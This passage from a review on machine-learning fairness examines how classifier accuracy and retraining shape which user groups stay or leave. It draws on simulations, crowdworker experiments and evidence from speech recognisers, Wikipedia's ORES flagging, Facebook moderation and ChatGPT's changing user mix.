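but people's incentive to qualify is proportional to $\mathrm{TPR}_k - \mathrm{FPR}_k$. More false positives make the slope steeper and the incentive weaker. Qualification rates therefore need not climb the profit curve, and cycles become possible.

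Under the replicator equation for headcounts, groups that receive unequal accuracy can't coexist for long. In these models neither group can disappear, so the groups can be unequal at equilibrium, with one remaining less qualified or more heavily policed indefinitely. But the excluded people are still in the population, so a police department can send an officer to a neglected area at any time, and an employer can hire from a group it has avoided.

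Better classification can help more here than in a headcount model. Liu and colleagues prove that if one rule perfectly identifies the qualified members of both groups, each group reaches its highest possible qualification rate in the only equilibrium where anyone qualifies. But this result requires people to respond to the incentive to qualify. The classifier of Paaßen and colleagues is also perfect, yet it drives one group's score to zero. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing both how accuracy varies with group mix and whether people become qualified because an institution accepts them, because qualifying would improve their chances, or because they see others in their group succeed.

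## Experiments with trained networks, simulated users and paid participants

Researchers can measure how accuracy varies with the group mix by training networks on different mixes. Measuring how people respond to accuracy requires people who are free to leave, but most experiments use an equation or a survey question instead.

### Memorised label noise in handwritten digits

Saig and Rosenfeld tested whether label noise can allow two groups to coexist when the learner is a neural network instead of a nearest-neighbour classifier. They used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. Group A received four times as many images of each even digit as group B, and B received four times as many of each odd digit as A. They changed 20% of the labels on each group's common digits to the next digit of the same parity, so some of A's zeros were labelled 2.

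A small convolutional network was trained on different fixed mixes of the groups, with 200 passes through the data, and tested on each group separately. Averaged over 50 repetitions, the groups' accuracy curves cross in the stable direction, at 80.4% test accuracy. The test labels contain the same noise, so a network that recognised every digit would score only 84%.

Accuracy on the training data was 98.7%. At an even mix, 16% of the training labels are wrong, so the network must have memorised at least 92% of the wrong labels to score this high. A new image that resembles a mislabelled one may then get the same wrong label. Let $e_{\text{even}}$ be the probability that this happens to an even digit, and $e_{\text{odd}}$ the probability for an odd digit. If the network makes no other mistakes, the accuracies are

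$$\mathrm{acc}_A = 0.84 - 0.48\,e_{\text{even}} - 0.20\,e_{\text{odd}}, \qquad \mathrm{acc}_B = 0.84 - 0.20\,e_{\text{even}} - 0.48\,e_{\text{odd}} .$$

The difference between them is

$$\mathrm{acc}_A - \mathrm{acc}_B = 0.28\,(e_{\text{odd}} - e_{\text{even}}).$$

When A grows, wrong labels become more common among even digits and rarer among odd ones. The network then makes more mistakes on even digits, and A's accuracy falls below B's. Stability therefore requires only that the network makes more mistakes on a digit when more of that digit's labels are wrong. At 80.4% accuracy, the network misclassifies about 5% of new images, although it has memorised nearly all the wrong labels in its training data.

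Mutual benefit also requires A to do better at the equal mix than it would alone. If A were alone, 20% of the labels on even digits would be wrong, compared with 16% on all digits at the equal mix. A does better at the equal mix only if this increase in wrong labels would raise the network's error rate on even digits by more than 42%. A vote among three neighbours meets this condition, but a single neighbour doesn't. Saig and Rosenfeld describe the network's equilibrium as mutualistic, which suggests that the network behaves more like the vote.

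This calculation leaves out the effect of any shortage of examples. As A grows, odd digits become scarcer in the training data, which hurts B more than A and so works against stability. MNIST has thousands of images of each digit, and they are easy to learn, so the noise matters more than the shortage. On a harder task with less data, the shortage could matter more and make the mix unstable, as it does for the maximum-margin classifier.

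The experiment shows that the mechanism works in a neural network, but Saig and Rosenfeld chose where to put the noise, so it does not show whether real label errors follow the same pattern. They suggest that something similar could happen if user groups come from different countries and each country's main language is harder to recognise because it has many accents.

### Mirrored photographs

The second experiment uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Group A has the original photographs and group B has mirror images. The correct labels are the same for both groups, so a network that can recognise an image either way round can label it correctly for both.

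Saig and Rosenfeld trained a ResNet-9, another convolutional network, on mixes of two groups, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Over 20 repetitions, a network trained and tested on one group was 92.6% accurate on average. With an even mix, accuracy was 93.5% for both groups, which means about 12% fewer errors. But the even mix is unstable, as it is with the maximum-margin classifier, because the larger group gets more accurate predictions.

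No users took part. Saig and Rosenfeld estimated accuracy between the eleven mixes by drawing straight lines, then updated the shares with a discrete form of the replicator equation:

$$p_k^{t+1} = p_k^t\,\frac{1+\mathrm{acc}_k}{1+\text{overall accuracy}} .$$

Under this rule, a constant accuracy gap of one percentage point would take about 350 steps to raise a group's share from 60% to 90%. A step has no fixed length in days or months, so the simulation predicts the direction of change but not when a platform would notice it.

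To stabilise the even mix, the researchers trained the classifier as if the two groups' current shares were swapped. In the simulation, the shares then returned to 50%. The simulation used accuracies calculated in advance at fixed mixes, so it tests the effect of training on the swapped mix. It doesn't show whether reweighting examples would have the same effect on a large network.

The size of the mutual benefit may also depend on how they created the groups. They set the mix by controlling the probability that the training code flips an image. Such code normally makes a new random choice on every pass, so at the even mix the network would see most photographs in both orientations. Real users would supply different photographs, each in only one orientation. With the same total number of photographs, B's would then replace half of A's, and the benefit might disappear.

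In both experiments, the groups have nearly interchangeable roles, so their equal accuracy at an even mix is unsurprising. The experiments test whether such a mix is stable and beneficial, but not how often such a mix exists for real groups. They also don't test the theorem about oracle learners when one group's best classifier is bad for the other, which is where the theorem predicts the strongest competition.

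### An autocomplete system judged by paid workers

Hashimoto and colleagues replaced the assumed retention function with answers from people. They used tweets that earlier researchers had sorted into African-American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE), and built autocomplete systems that suggest the next word from the one before it. Each system was trained on 366,361 tweets, with AAE making up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of them. For each mix, they trained one system to minimize average loss and another with their robust rule.

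Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one dialect with an on-screen keyboard and one of the systems. Fifty workers tried each combination of dialect and system, so there were 1,000 tasks. Afterwards, workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the system's suggestions. Hashimoto and colleagues treated the proportion who said yes as the retention rate.

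For AAE, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction and retention for SAE fell slightly. If the retention rates from the survey stayed constant, the simulated number of AAE users would settle at 6.7 times the number who arrive per round, double the 3.3 times expected without robust training.

The long-run numbers are sensitive to sampling error in the retention rates. With only 50 answers, an observed retention rate of 85% has a margin of error of about ten points at 95% confidence. The true rate could plausibly be 75%, at which the population would settle at four times arrivals, or 95%, at which it would settle at twenty times. Hashimoto and colleagues reduce the noise by fitting curves across all five mixes and requiring retention to change in only one direction as the mix changes. But this requirement also builds part of the expected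 feedback into the curves. Their lowest AAE share was 10%, so the simulation has no direct measurements for a group that has almost disappeared.

Workers were also assigned a dialect, which may not have been the one they write in. The retention question was whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. Someone who writes in SAE but had to retype AAE tweets might answer no even if the system completed those tweets well. The satisfaction score has a similar problem because, according to the appendix text, it came from a question about how happy workers were with the paid task as a whole.

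The workers' comments suggest that they valued completed slang more than completed common words, but the training loss doesn't distinguish between the two. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that their loss is slightly mismatched with satisfaction. The proof about oracle learners assumes that there is no such mismatch.

The study provides evidence that a different training rule can change how people judge a system. It doesn't show that a group shrinks after bad predictions or that retraining on the remaining users makes those predictions worse. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated these steps because a live experiment would have been too expensive.

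### How much of a skewed mix comes from retraining

Zhang and colleagues simulated score thresholds, assuming that a user's chance of staying equals the classifier's accuracy on the user's group. Under this assumption, a group's size settles at its arrivals per round divided by the classifier's error rate on that group. When the groups shared a threshold, group B came to dominate.

Part of this happens because B is easier to classify. The scores of its two labels overlap less than A's, so B would have a lower error rate even if each group had its own best threshold. The table separates this effect from retraining, using the parameters that Zhang and colleagues give and equal arrivals. Headcounts are multiples of one group's arrivals per round. (One pair of limits for B's scores appears in the wrong order in their appendix, and the calculation swaps it back.)

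| Threshold | A's error | B's error | A's headcount | B's headcount | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, trained once at an even mix | 8.8% | 2.8% | 11 | 35 | 76% |
| Shared, retrained every round | 11.8% | 1.5% | 9 | 66 | 89% |
| Best for each group separately | 6.9% | 1.4% | 15 | 70 | 83% |
| Equal loss | 6.9% | 6.9% | 15 | 15 | 50% |

Retraining raises B's share from 76% to 89% and lowers A's headcount by about a quarter. But B would make up 83% of users even if neither group had to compromise, so comparing the final mix only with the even mix of arrivals would exaggerate the harm from retraining. Requiring equal loss keeps the groups the same size by making B's error rate about five times as high as necessary. A does no better under this rule than it would with its own best threshold.

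*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* handles this problem with a control.

In this 2026 simulation study, the researchers run each recommender once with retraining and once without, keeping everything else unchanged, and attribute only the difference between the two runs to the feedback loop.

The conclusions of Zhang and colleagues also depend on why users leave. When departures depended on the type of error that equal opportunity equalises, equal opportunity preserved the mix better than the other constraints. When users responded to the error rate for people in their group with the same label, none of the four constraints preserved the mix. In another run, the classifier was trained on the remaining users instead of being given the true distributions. The gap between the groups then widened further under every constraint except equal loss,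 because the shrinking group also supplied too few training examples.

They also trained classifiers on Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with groups defined by sex, race or nationality. The dataset has no record of anyone leaving a service, so they used the same retention rule. Using real data makes the differences in accuracy more realistic, but it doesn't test that rule.

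Two more recent papers on recommenders have the same limitation, because a model generates the users' later choices. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, start from Amazon purchase data and retrain the recommender periodically. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) also models repeated retraining.

### Whether people leave

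*Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments, with 368, 713 and 416 participants, who played small business owners applying to an AI model for loans. They started with 600 coins, paid 50 for each application and received 100 if the model approved it. After the first application, they could choose to stop or to apply up to nine more times, with or without paying 5 coins to try to improve their credit score.

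In the unfair version of the first experiment, one group's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher at every credit level, which made each application worth 20 coins more to that group on average. The disadvantaged group considered the model less fair, but Gemalmaz and Yin found no effect of unfairness on people's willingness to continue in any of the three experiments. In their earlier 2022 study, where participants couldn't improve their scores, bias towards or against a person's own group did affect whether they stayed.

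The same kind of unfairness can therefore have different effects depending on what else people can do, which is a problem for models that use one fixed retention function. The experiments are a limited test of such models because participants had no rival bank to switch to and could apply only ten times. They also responded to approvals rather than accuracy, so the results apply more directly to lending than to speech recognition.

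Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, measured actual departures in a field experiment on a Japanese job-matching service. They first found that users with few recent matches were much more likely to leave. They then changed the ranking that some recruiters saw, boosting suitable candidates who had received fewer than three recent recruiter messages. Over four weeks, with about 20,000 users in each comparison group, the boost multiplied the odds of leaving by 0.957 ($p = 0.128$), with a 95% interval from roughly a 10% reduction to a 1% increase.

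Poor service was strongly associated with departure, but the platform's attempt to improve service had no clear effect. People with few matches may also be less interested in finding a job, and so more likely to leave anyway. The experiment may also have been too weak to detect a real effect, because recruiters from both groups saw many of the same users. In either case, estimating a retention function from the association alone could overstate how strongly users respond to accuracy.

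### Putting people's choices back into training

Experiments with real participants often calculate the effect of retraining instead of retraining a model. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, 2024) asked 1,408 people to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, with suggestions from models of different quality. They used the answers to estimate how good people's solutions would be at each level of model quality. From these estimates, they calculated that performance would settle at about 92% of the best possible value if every new model learned perfectly from the latest human solutions. But participants never used a model that had learned from their own answers, and the study concerned the quality of labels, not the mix of groups.

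Other experiments only make participants believe that the model is learning. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), some participants were told that their feedback would update the system between the three rounds, and a 45-second pause made this more believable. The researchers changed only this explanation, so the experiment can show how people react to the idea of an update, but not how an update would affect later accuracy.

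The closest example of a complete loop comes from a short-video platform. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign that showed randomly chosen users more videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender learned from users' responses that they liked celebrity content and then showed them more of it.

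Random assignment makes it credible that the campaign caused the increase. The recommender's role is less certain, because Luo and colleagues infer it from later changes in what users saw and watched, and had no comparison group whose recommender had stopped learning. The experiment measured use and content, so it is evidence that a temporary change can persist through a learning system, but not that one group of users displaces another.

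Displacement is hard to test with an ordinary randomised trial. If a platform randomises individual users but trains on everyone's data, the treated users also change the model that the control users receive. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes this problem and notes that keeping the two groups' data separate is often infeasible. The platform could randomise whole countries instead, but this leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

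An experiment on group mix would need a separate classifier for each market, trained only on that market's users. The developer could retrain the classifier in some markets and leave it unchanged in others, then record who joins and leaves. The starting mix should also vary. Suppose some retrained markets start with 40% B speakers and otherwise similar ones start with 60%. If the mixes move towards each other, there is a stable mix between them. If they move apart, there is an unstable mix between them. If they stay where they are, either the equilibrium is neutral or users respond too weakly to accuracy for the experiment to detect.

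## Evidence from deployed systems

Researchers have mostly studied the parts of the feedback loop separately in deployed systems. They have measured how accurate the systems are for different groups and followed people whose contributions a classifier helped to reject. OpenAI has also published figures on how the mix of ChatGPT users has changed.

### Accuracy by accent and language

The usual measure for a speech recogniser is its *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. For each set, it measured the gap in error rate between a standard US or British accent and the accent with the highest average error rate. The gap, averaged over the recognisers, ranged from 9 percentage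 points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English.

The gap is for the worst-served accent in each set, so a typical minority accent would show a smaller one. Newer recognisers haven't reliably closed the gap, which narrowed significantly in only two of the eight sets. In one of those two, the newest recogniser's gap was back at the average for the whole period. The tests compared only 16 recognisers, so they could have missed a slow improvement in the other sets.

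Some new speech recognition systems were much less accurate for minority accents than earlier ones. On one dataset, the error rate for English speakers whose first language is Nkore, spoken in Uganda, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with an earlier version of OpenAI's Whisper. Metzger and colleagues attribute such declines to the tests that developers choose. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports considered accents, so a developer would notice a decline in accuracy for mainstream US English but could easily miss one for other accents.

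This explanation doesn't require any users to leave, because developers can train on speech from other sources, as OpenAI did when it trained the first Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings from the internet. A recogniser can have high error rates on an accent that is rare in such a collection even if all the accent's speakers keep using the product. The lasting gaps don't fit an equilibrium of the replicator equation, where all surviving groups get equal accuracy. If these recognisers' users have similar gaps in accuracy, either the user mix is still shifting or something other than accuracy determines who stays.

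In the models with several providers, badly served groups can often switch to another product, but in practice switching may not help. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested eleven dictation systems and found error rates below 5% on several sets of European speech, but between 49% and 62% on Emirati Arabic. Part of that difference may come from spelling, since Arabic dialects have no standard spelling and a correct transcript can be scored as wrong. Of 220 clips in languages other than English, 21 had error rates above 30% in every system, and 20 of those were in Emirati or Saudi Arabic, so these speakers had no good alternative among the eleven.

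Language models also work less well in *low-resource* languages, which have little text online. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Google's Gemini-3-Flash scored 93.0 on average when translating through sequences of high-resource languages and 79.4 through sequences of low-resource ones. In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) asked eight models 50 questions and found them 14 to 17 percentage points worse in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. The answers stayed fluent even where they were less accurate. People who don't notice a mistake have no reason to leave because of it, so a retention function based on measured accuracy could overstate how many people leave.

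The measured size of these gaps depends on the quality of the tests. According to *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), translation errors and scoring details can distort comparisons between languages. In the paper's first results, GPT-5 did 17.6% worse in French than in English, which would be surprising for a language with so much text online.

Unlike the accent gaps, the language gaps appear to be closing. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, average scores for low-resource translation rose from 0.33 to 0.51 across successive model releases, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. These scores come from different models rather than one model retrained on its users, but they show that accuracy for a poorly represented group can rise quickly when developers improve their models in other ways. Such improvements could outweigh any harm from the group's small share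 of users.

### What people do after errors

In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) asked 30 African American users of voice technology to keep a diary for two weeks. Earlier research had found error rates up to twice as high for African American speakers as for white speakers. Twenty-eight of the participants said they changed how they spoke so that the technology would understand them. Some also gave up on using it for particular tasks and did them by hand.

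The study by Mengesha and colleagues can't show how many people stop using voice technology, because they recruited only people who used it at least a few times a month and so excluded anyone who had already abandoned it. They also chose participants who believed errors happened because of the way they spoke, and had no comparison group from another background.

Most of the models keep each group's data fixed, which rules out the participants' main response. If African American users keep using the system but avoid their usual dialect, their share of the recordings stays the same while the dialect becomes rarer in the training data, so a developer who tracked only the group mix would miss the change.

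Wikipedia's public edit histories record who actually stops contributing, whereas the autocomplete study relied on what paid workers said they would do. For *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2012), Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues sampled 100 new editors from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Raters who couldn't see the dates judged 1,708 of them to be acting in good faith. The researchers then checked whether these newcomers edited again two to six months after their first session.

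Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of good-faith newcomers who had an edit *reverted* (completely undone) in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing after two months fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. Each half-year contains only about 80 good-faith newcomers, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but retention did not recover afterwards.

First-session reverts can explain only part of this decline. If every reverted newcomer had left for good and the others had stayed at the same rate in both years, the extra reverts would have reduced survival from 25.6% to about 22.3%, less than a quarter of the observed fall. Other changes must have mattered more. Halfaker and colleagues point to the deletion of newcomers' articles and increasingly rigid rules, and discuss an earlier suggestion that there was less left to write.

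They also estimated the effect of reverts while accounting for the year, the number of edits and several other factors. A revert in the first session was associated with about 39% lower odds of survival. The odds were lower still if a bot or someone using an automated tool made the revert. The central estimate of this further reduction is almost 90%, but the 95% interval runs from 3% to 99%.

Even a precise estimate wouldn't show that classification errors caused the departures, because newcomers whose edits were reverted may have been less skilled or less committed to begin with. The tools also changed how people treated newcomers. Editors using Huggle, a program for rejecting suspicious edits with one click, replied to only 7% of newcomers who tried to discuss a revert, while editors who reverted by hand replied to 56% in 2010. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill repeated some of the tests on hundreds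 of wikis hosted by Wikia and reproduced some of the findings, so the pattern is not limited to Wikipedia.

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) isolated the classifier's effect more convincingly. On 23 language editions of Wikipedia, a system called ORES estimated how likely each edit was to be damaging, and an interface highlighted edits whose scores passed certain thresholds. Edits just below and just above a threshold are nearly alike except for the highlighting, so a jump in reverts at the threshold is probably an effect of the highlighting.

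At the lowest threshold, a flag raised the chance of a revert from about 6% to 17%. At the next one, it raised the chance from about 25% to 47%. The effect also differed between groups of editors. A registered editor without a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile, is often a newcomer. The estimates for the lowest threshold are:

| Editor | Reverted without a flag | Reverted with a flag |
|---|---|---|
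| Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Flags narrowed the gap in revert rates between unregistered and registered editors from 9 percentage points to 5, although ORES itself was biased against unregistered editors. But among registered editors, flags widened the gap between those with and without a user page from under 2 points to almost 11, with those without one reverted more often. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found no sign that flags made other editors more likely to overturn the reverts, so many of the extra reverts may have been justified. They didn't measure whether the reverted editors left.

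*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) made a similar comparison on Facebook, using 412 million comments by US users, and did measure later activity. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook automatically deleted most comments above a threshold and usually only hid those just below it from the default view.

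Users without a recent violation posted about 4.6 fewer comments in the week after a deletion, a reduction of about a third from the average of 13 among those just below the threshold. Over 28 days, the estimated reduction was only 2 comments, with an interval from 10 fewer to 6 more. The users seem to have returned to their earlier habits, although the data don't exclude a lasting effect.

This is the strongest evidence here that a classifier's decision changes how much people participate, but it concerns comments that probably broke the rules. Someone who lost an innocent comment might react more strongly. Facebook users may also have stayed because their friends were there, and people with an easy alternative might not have come back. The researchers compared deleted comments with hidden ones, so the effect of deletion could be larger relative to no action.

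### The changing mix of ChatGPT users

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, followed ChatGPT's consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Early users were disproportionately male, but among users whose first names OpenAI could classify as typically masculine or feminine, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), the share of usage from people with feminine names was still growing in the first quarter of 2026.

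A small accuracy advantage would be enough to produce such a shift. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of one group's size to the other's grows at a rate equal to the difference between their growth rates. The ratio of feminine to masculine names rose from 0.59 to 1.08 in 18 months, so the group with feminine names grew about 3.4 percentage points a month faster. With the request and invitation rates from the example of accents A and B, an accuracy advantage of 1.1 percentage points would produce this difference.

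The same trend could appear even if ChatGPT were equally accurate for men and women. Suppose women make up half of the people who will eventually use it, but men tend to join a year earlier. The share of women then starts low and rises towards one half, even if nobody leaves. Marketing, news coverage and recommendations from friends could also have reached the two groups at different times.

Changes in the product range complicate the comparison further. OpenAI's figures for early 2026 exclude its business and education products and its coding agent, Codex. The company thinks Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. If men moved more of their work to Codex, women's share of the remaining messages would rise without any change in how well ChatGPT served them. Shares can also shift while every group grows. In that quarter, users over 35 gained share even though users of all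 ages sent more messages.

The trend across countries is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the loop, in which accuracy alone determines growth. By May 2025, ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. OpenAI's fastest relative growth since July 2023 has been in Africa and Asia. Many people there speak low-resource languages, in which language models are less accurate, so under the simple version these groups should have been losing share.

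Differences in AI adoption between countries fit the idea that poor accuracy discourages use. Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab compared 147 countries and economies in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025). After accounting for income, electricity, internet access and age, it estimated that the share of people using AI was about 20% lower where low-resource languages dominate. This comparison can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of other differences between the countries, such as schooling, advertising and ways to pay.

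A country can have low adoption and fast growth at the same time. If one country goes from 1 user per 100 people to 4 while another of the same size goes from 20 to 40, the first country's share of their combined users rises from about 5% to 9%, even though the gap in adoption grows from 19 users per 100 people to 36. OpenAI mentions its free plan and its low-cost Go plan alongside the growth figures, and cheaper access could have attracted people despite worse answers. The answers were also improving in many languages.

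Users may type in a language other than their country's main one. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) notes that large-scale evidence on this had been lacking. If people in a country with a low-resource language use ChatGPT in English, a comparison of countries would count them as badly served, although they may get much better answers than neighbours who don't speak English.

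### From departures back to training

None of these studies follows a group through the whole loop, in which errors lead its members to leave and the retrained classifier then serves the group worse. The recogniser tests don't record who uses each product, and the studies of Wikipedia and Facebook don't examine what later classifiers learned. OpenAI's figures describe the mix of users, but not whose conversations the company trained on or how accurate the answers were for each group.

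Wikipedia comes closest to having all the necessary records. Its developers trained the classifier ORES partly on edits by established editors, which they assumed were not damaging. Newcomers who leave early never become established, so their good edits don't enter the training data this way. ORES could therefore become more likely to flag the kinds of edits newcomers make as damaging, causing more reverts and more departures. Volunteers also labelled some edits without seeing signs of who had made them, which may limit the bias, much as crime reports from residents do in the policing urn model.

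A researcher could test this because departed newcomers' edits remain in the public history. They could first compare newcomers whose edits scored just above a threshold with those whose edits scored just below it, to see whether flags made newcomers more likely to leave. They could then train one version of ORES on the usual data and another with extra labelled edits from newcomers who left. If the second version flagged fewer good edits by later newcomers, the missing data had been making the classifier worse for them.
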